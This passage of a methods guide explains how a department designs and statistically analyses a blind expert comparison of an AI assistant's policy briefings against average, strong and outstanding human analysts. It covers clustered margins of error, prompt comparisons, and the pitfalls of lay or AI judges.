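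Three analysts also write a briefing for each task. One is a typical member of staff, one has a strong record, and one is among the few whose briefings colleagues consider outstanding. All the briefings use the same template and length limit, which makes it harder to guess who wrote each one. In total, there are 1,200 AI briefings and 120 human ones.

### Making expert comparisons affordable

Comparing every AI briefing with all three human ones would take 1,200 hours (3,600 comparisons at 20 minutes each). The department reduces this to 570 hours by dividing the work into three steps.

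| Step | What an expert reads in one sitting | Sittings | Minutes each | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring | All ten AI briefings for one task and prompt, mixed with the three human ones | 120 | 65 | 130 |
| Ranking | One AI briefing and the three human ones | 600 | 40 | 400 |
| Best of ten | The top-scoring AI briefing and the outstanding human one | 120 | 20 | 40 |

In the scoring step, one expert marks all ten runs from 0 to 100, so that differences between experts aren't mistaken for differences between runs. For the ranking step, the department picks five of the ten runs at random. Each ranking compares the AI briefing with all three human ones, which gives 200 comparisons for each prompt and level of human work. Different experts judge the best of the ten runs, because its top score may be partly due to luck.

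Fifteen experts rank the briefings blind. Each ranks one set per task, so nobody sees the same human briefing twice and guesses which one is new. They also write down their reasons, as three experts did when they ranked human and AI policy proposals for *Can Large Language Models Become Policy Refinement Partners?* (2025), a study of social security in China.

Before anyone sees the results, the department decides that the win rate against outstanding briefings will be the main test of excellence. Otherwise it could compare three pairs of prompts at three levels of human work and report whichever difference looked best. With nine independent comparisons and no real differences, the chance that at least one is significant at the usual 5% level is 37%.

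### Reading the results

The spread is the standard deviation of the ten runs' scores on the same task, averaged over the tasks.

| Prompt | Mean score | Spread between runs | Beats average | Beats strong | Beats outstanding | Best of ten beats outstanding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 63 | 3 | 88% | 30% | 4% | 3 of 40 tasks |
| Detailed | 64 | 3 | 90% | 34% | 5% | 4 of 40 tasks |
| Tuned | 65 | 3 | 91% | 36% | 5% | 4 of 40 tasks |

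The average, strong and outstanding human briefings had mean scores of 52, 68 and 80. Experts ranked the outstanding briefing above the average one in 99% of sets and above the strong one in 90%. The tasks therefore left room for excellent work, and the experts could recognise it.

With the plain prompt, the spread is 3 points, so a user would get a briefing of about the same standard each time. That standard is well above the average analyst's, but the assistant loses to a strong analyst in 70% of comparisons and almost always loses to an outstanding one. Even the strong human briefings beat the outstanding ones 10% of the time, so the assistant's few wins against outstanding analysts aren't evidence that it is sometimes excellent. If it were, the best of its ten briefings should have shown it, but the best of ten won on only three tasks.

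The detailed prompt raises the briefings' win rate against strong analysts from 30% to 34% but hardly changes the results against outstanding ones. Tuning adds another point to the mean score but does not improve results at the top. The verdict is that the assistant is consistently average to good, with no sign of excellence. This applies only to this version of the assistant with these prompts, so a new version would need a new test.

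### Results that would change the verdict

Each row of the next table changes one figure and shows what would probably change with it.

| Figure that changes | What changes with it | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | Steady and average to good, with no sign of excellence |
| Spread between runs rises from 3 to 12 | The best of ten beats the outstanding briefing on about 22 tasks instead of 4 | Excellent but unsteady |
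| Win rate against outstanding work rises from 5% to 45%, with the tuned prompt only | The tuned prompt's mean score rises from 65 to about 79 | Held back by the prompt |
| Win rate against outstanding work rises to 50% with every prompt | Mean scores rise to about 80 | Steady and excellent |
| Experts rank outstanding human work above average human work in 55% of sets instead of 99% | All the assistant's win rates move towards 50% | The test cannot tell |

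If the spread were 12 and the mean score stayed at 64, a single briefing from the assistant would still beat the outstanding one only about 14% of the time. The assistant would also lose to average analysts more often, about 21% of the time instead of 10%. The department could still get excellent work from it by having an expert choose among ten drafts, if the expert's time cost less than writing the briefing.

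If only the tuned prompt did well, the plain prompt might be at fault. But the department would first have to check that the tuned prompt didn't give away the answers, for example with an instruction to look for grants that are about to end.

In the last two rows, the assistant wins about half its comparisons with outstanding work, but the results mean different things. If experts also can't tell outstanding human briefings from average ones, the tasks may be too easy or the experts may be poor judges. The experts therefore have to compare the human briefings with each other as well as with the assistant's.

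### How far to trust the percentages

For $n$ independent comparisons and a win rate $p$, the usual 95% margin of error is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With 200 comparisons and a win rate near 50%, the margin of error is about 7 percentage points. But the department's 200 comparisons come from only 40 tasks. If the assistant misses the footnote about the bus grant once, it will probably miss it on the other runs too, and its output is compared with the same three human briefings each time. So five comparisons on one task provide less information than five comparisons on different tasks.

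Statisticians call such a group of related results a cluster. The intraclass correlation, $\rho$, measures how alike the results within a cluster are. It is 0 if they are no more alike than results from different tasks, and 1 if they are always the same. With $m$ comparisons per task, the number of independent comparisons that would be equally informative is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

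| $\rho$ | Equivalent independent comparisons | Margin near 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 6.9 points |
| 0.3 | 91 | 10.3 points |
| 0.74 | 50 | 13.8 points |
| 1 | 40 | 15.5 points |

*How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (Zhou, Wen and colleagues, 2026) measured $\rho$ for models that attempted 99 programming problems five times each. It ranged from 0.59 to 0.95, with a median of 0.74. Suppose the department's $\rho$ is 0.3. A value lower than those in the paper is plausible because a different expert ranks each run, and disagreements between experts make results on the same task less alike.

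The department can calculate the margin without knowing $\rho$. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends clustered standard errors, which account for the similarity within each group. When every task has the same number of comparisons, this amounts to calculating each task's win rate and treating the 40 rates as the data. On one reading test with several questions per passage, Miller found that the clustered standard error was three times the ordinary one.

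Another method is to draw 40 tasks at random, allowing repeats, keep all five comparisons for each, and recalculate the win rate. Repeating this thousands of times shows how much the rate depends on the choice of tasks. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) provides free software for this.

Neither method works well with very few tasks. If the department had spread its 200 comparisons over four tasks, the margin would have been about 27 points even with a $\rho$ of 0.3. When Qiu tried resampling on programming tasks from only four software projects, intervals that should have contained the true score 95% of the time did so 82% of the time, and 53% of the time with two projects.

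The right margin also depends on whether the department wants to know about these 40 briefings or about future ones. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards agency NIST, separates performance on the questions in a test from performance on all similar questions. For these 40 briefings alone, the margin near 50% would be about 6 points, because luck in the choice of tasks wouldn't matter. For future briefings it is about 10, so the simple figure of 7 is wrong for both purposes.

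### The 5% result and the differences between prompts

*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows that the usual formula is unreliable for small samples and for rates near 0% or 100%. If the assistant had never beaten an outstanding briefing, the formula would give a margin of zero, as if a win were impossible. The paper recommends alternatives such as the Wilson interval, which stays between 0% and 100% and doesn't shrink to zero width. With 91 equivalent comparisons, the Wilson interval for the 5% win rate runs from about 2% to 12%, still far below the 50% expected of an assistant as good as the outstanding analysts.

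The experts are another source of uncertainty. An expert who likes cautious prose may favour the assistant on every task, so one expert's 40 rankings aren't independent either. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) finds that ignoring raters' habits across items makes results look more certain than they are. The department should therefore resample experts as well as tasks. This would widen the interval somewhat but is very unlikely to bring it near 50%.

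To compare prompts, the department subtracts one prompt's win rate from the other's on each task, so that differences in difficulty largely cancel out. Against strong analysts, the tuned prompt won 6 points more often than the plain one. If the differences on single tasks have a standard deviation of 28 points, the margin is

$$1.96 \times \frac{28}{\sqrt{40}} \approx 9 \text{ points}$$

The true effect could therefore be anything from a loss of 3 points to a gain of 15. Treating the two sets of results as unrelated would give a margin of about 14 points. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives an example with 164 programming problems in which pairing and averaging repeated answers reduced the smallest detectable difference from 11 points to between 2 and 4.

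Even with pairing, the department would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it were at least 12 points, so it can't say that tuning made no difference against strong analysts. But it can rule out the 40-point rise against outstanding analysts that would have meant the prompt was limiting the assistant's performance.

### Whether to add runs or tasks

Doubling the ranked runs per task from five to ten would reduce the 10.3-point margin to 9.4. Adding 40 new tasks, with five ranked runs each, would reduce it to 7.3. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (2025) describes a similar choice in an international test of AI answers. The organisers checked only the first source cited for each sentence so that their budget would cover more topics.

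New tasks are expensive, though, because each needs three human briefings. Zhou and colleagues give a formula for the best number of runs per task, which can be written as

$$R^* = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{\rho} \times \frac{\text{cost of a new task}}{\text{cost of another run}}}$$

If each human briefing takes eight hours to write, a new task takes 24 hours to prepare. Ranking another run under all three prompts takes two hours. With a $\rho$ of 0.3, the formula gives 5.3, so five runs per task is about right. If suitable human briefings already existed and preparing a task took only an hour, the best number of runs per task would be about one. The department would still want several runs on some tasks, because a single run can't show how consistent the assistant is.

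### How the same briefings could earn the wrong verdict

Suppose the department had used lay readers instead of policy experts. The assistant's briefings read smoothly, while the outstanding briefing on bus travel has a paragraph on an awkward budget footnote. Lay readers might prefer the assistant's version in 55% of comparisons, much as lay readers in Chakrabarty and Dhillon's study tended to prefer AI passages that trained writers usually rejected. The assistant would then look steady and excellent according to the table of verdicts.

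An AI judge could make the same mistake, and a careless check might not reveal it. Suppose the department tests the judge only on comparisons with average human briefings, using the detailed prompt. A judge that always chose the AI briefing would agree with the experts 90% of the time. That looks impressive, since GDPval's experts agreed with each other on only 71% of comparisons. But the same judge would also choose the AI briefing every time when comparing it with the outstanding briefings.

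A small check is weak evidence even when it covers the right material. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), which estimates how much economic value AI produces per unit of energy, compares an AI judge with human experts on 32 pairs of work products. The judge and the experts agreed on 23 pairs, or 72%, but a sample that small is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 55% to 84%. Patwardhan and colleagues built an automated grader that agreed with experts 66% of the time, only five percentage points below the rate at which experts agreed with each other, and still didn't consider it a full substitute for experts.

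The department could check a judge against its 600 expert rankings, including those that compare two human briefings. Always favouring AI text can't improve a judge's score on those comparisons. Measuring how closely the assistant's wording matches an outstanding briefing would be cheaper, but *Sci2Pol* (Wu, Furnas and colleagues, 2026) found that two standard measures of text similarity failed to capture the quality of policy briefs.

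Even with expert judges, the department could reach the wrong verdict if it had collected only average human briefings. It would see the assistant win about 90% of the time and might announce that the assistant outperforms human analysts. An assistant as good as the outstanding analysts would win almost 100% of those comparisons, only about 10 points more. Against outstanding briefings, the two assistants' win rates would differ by 45 points.
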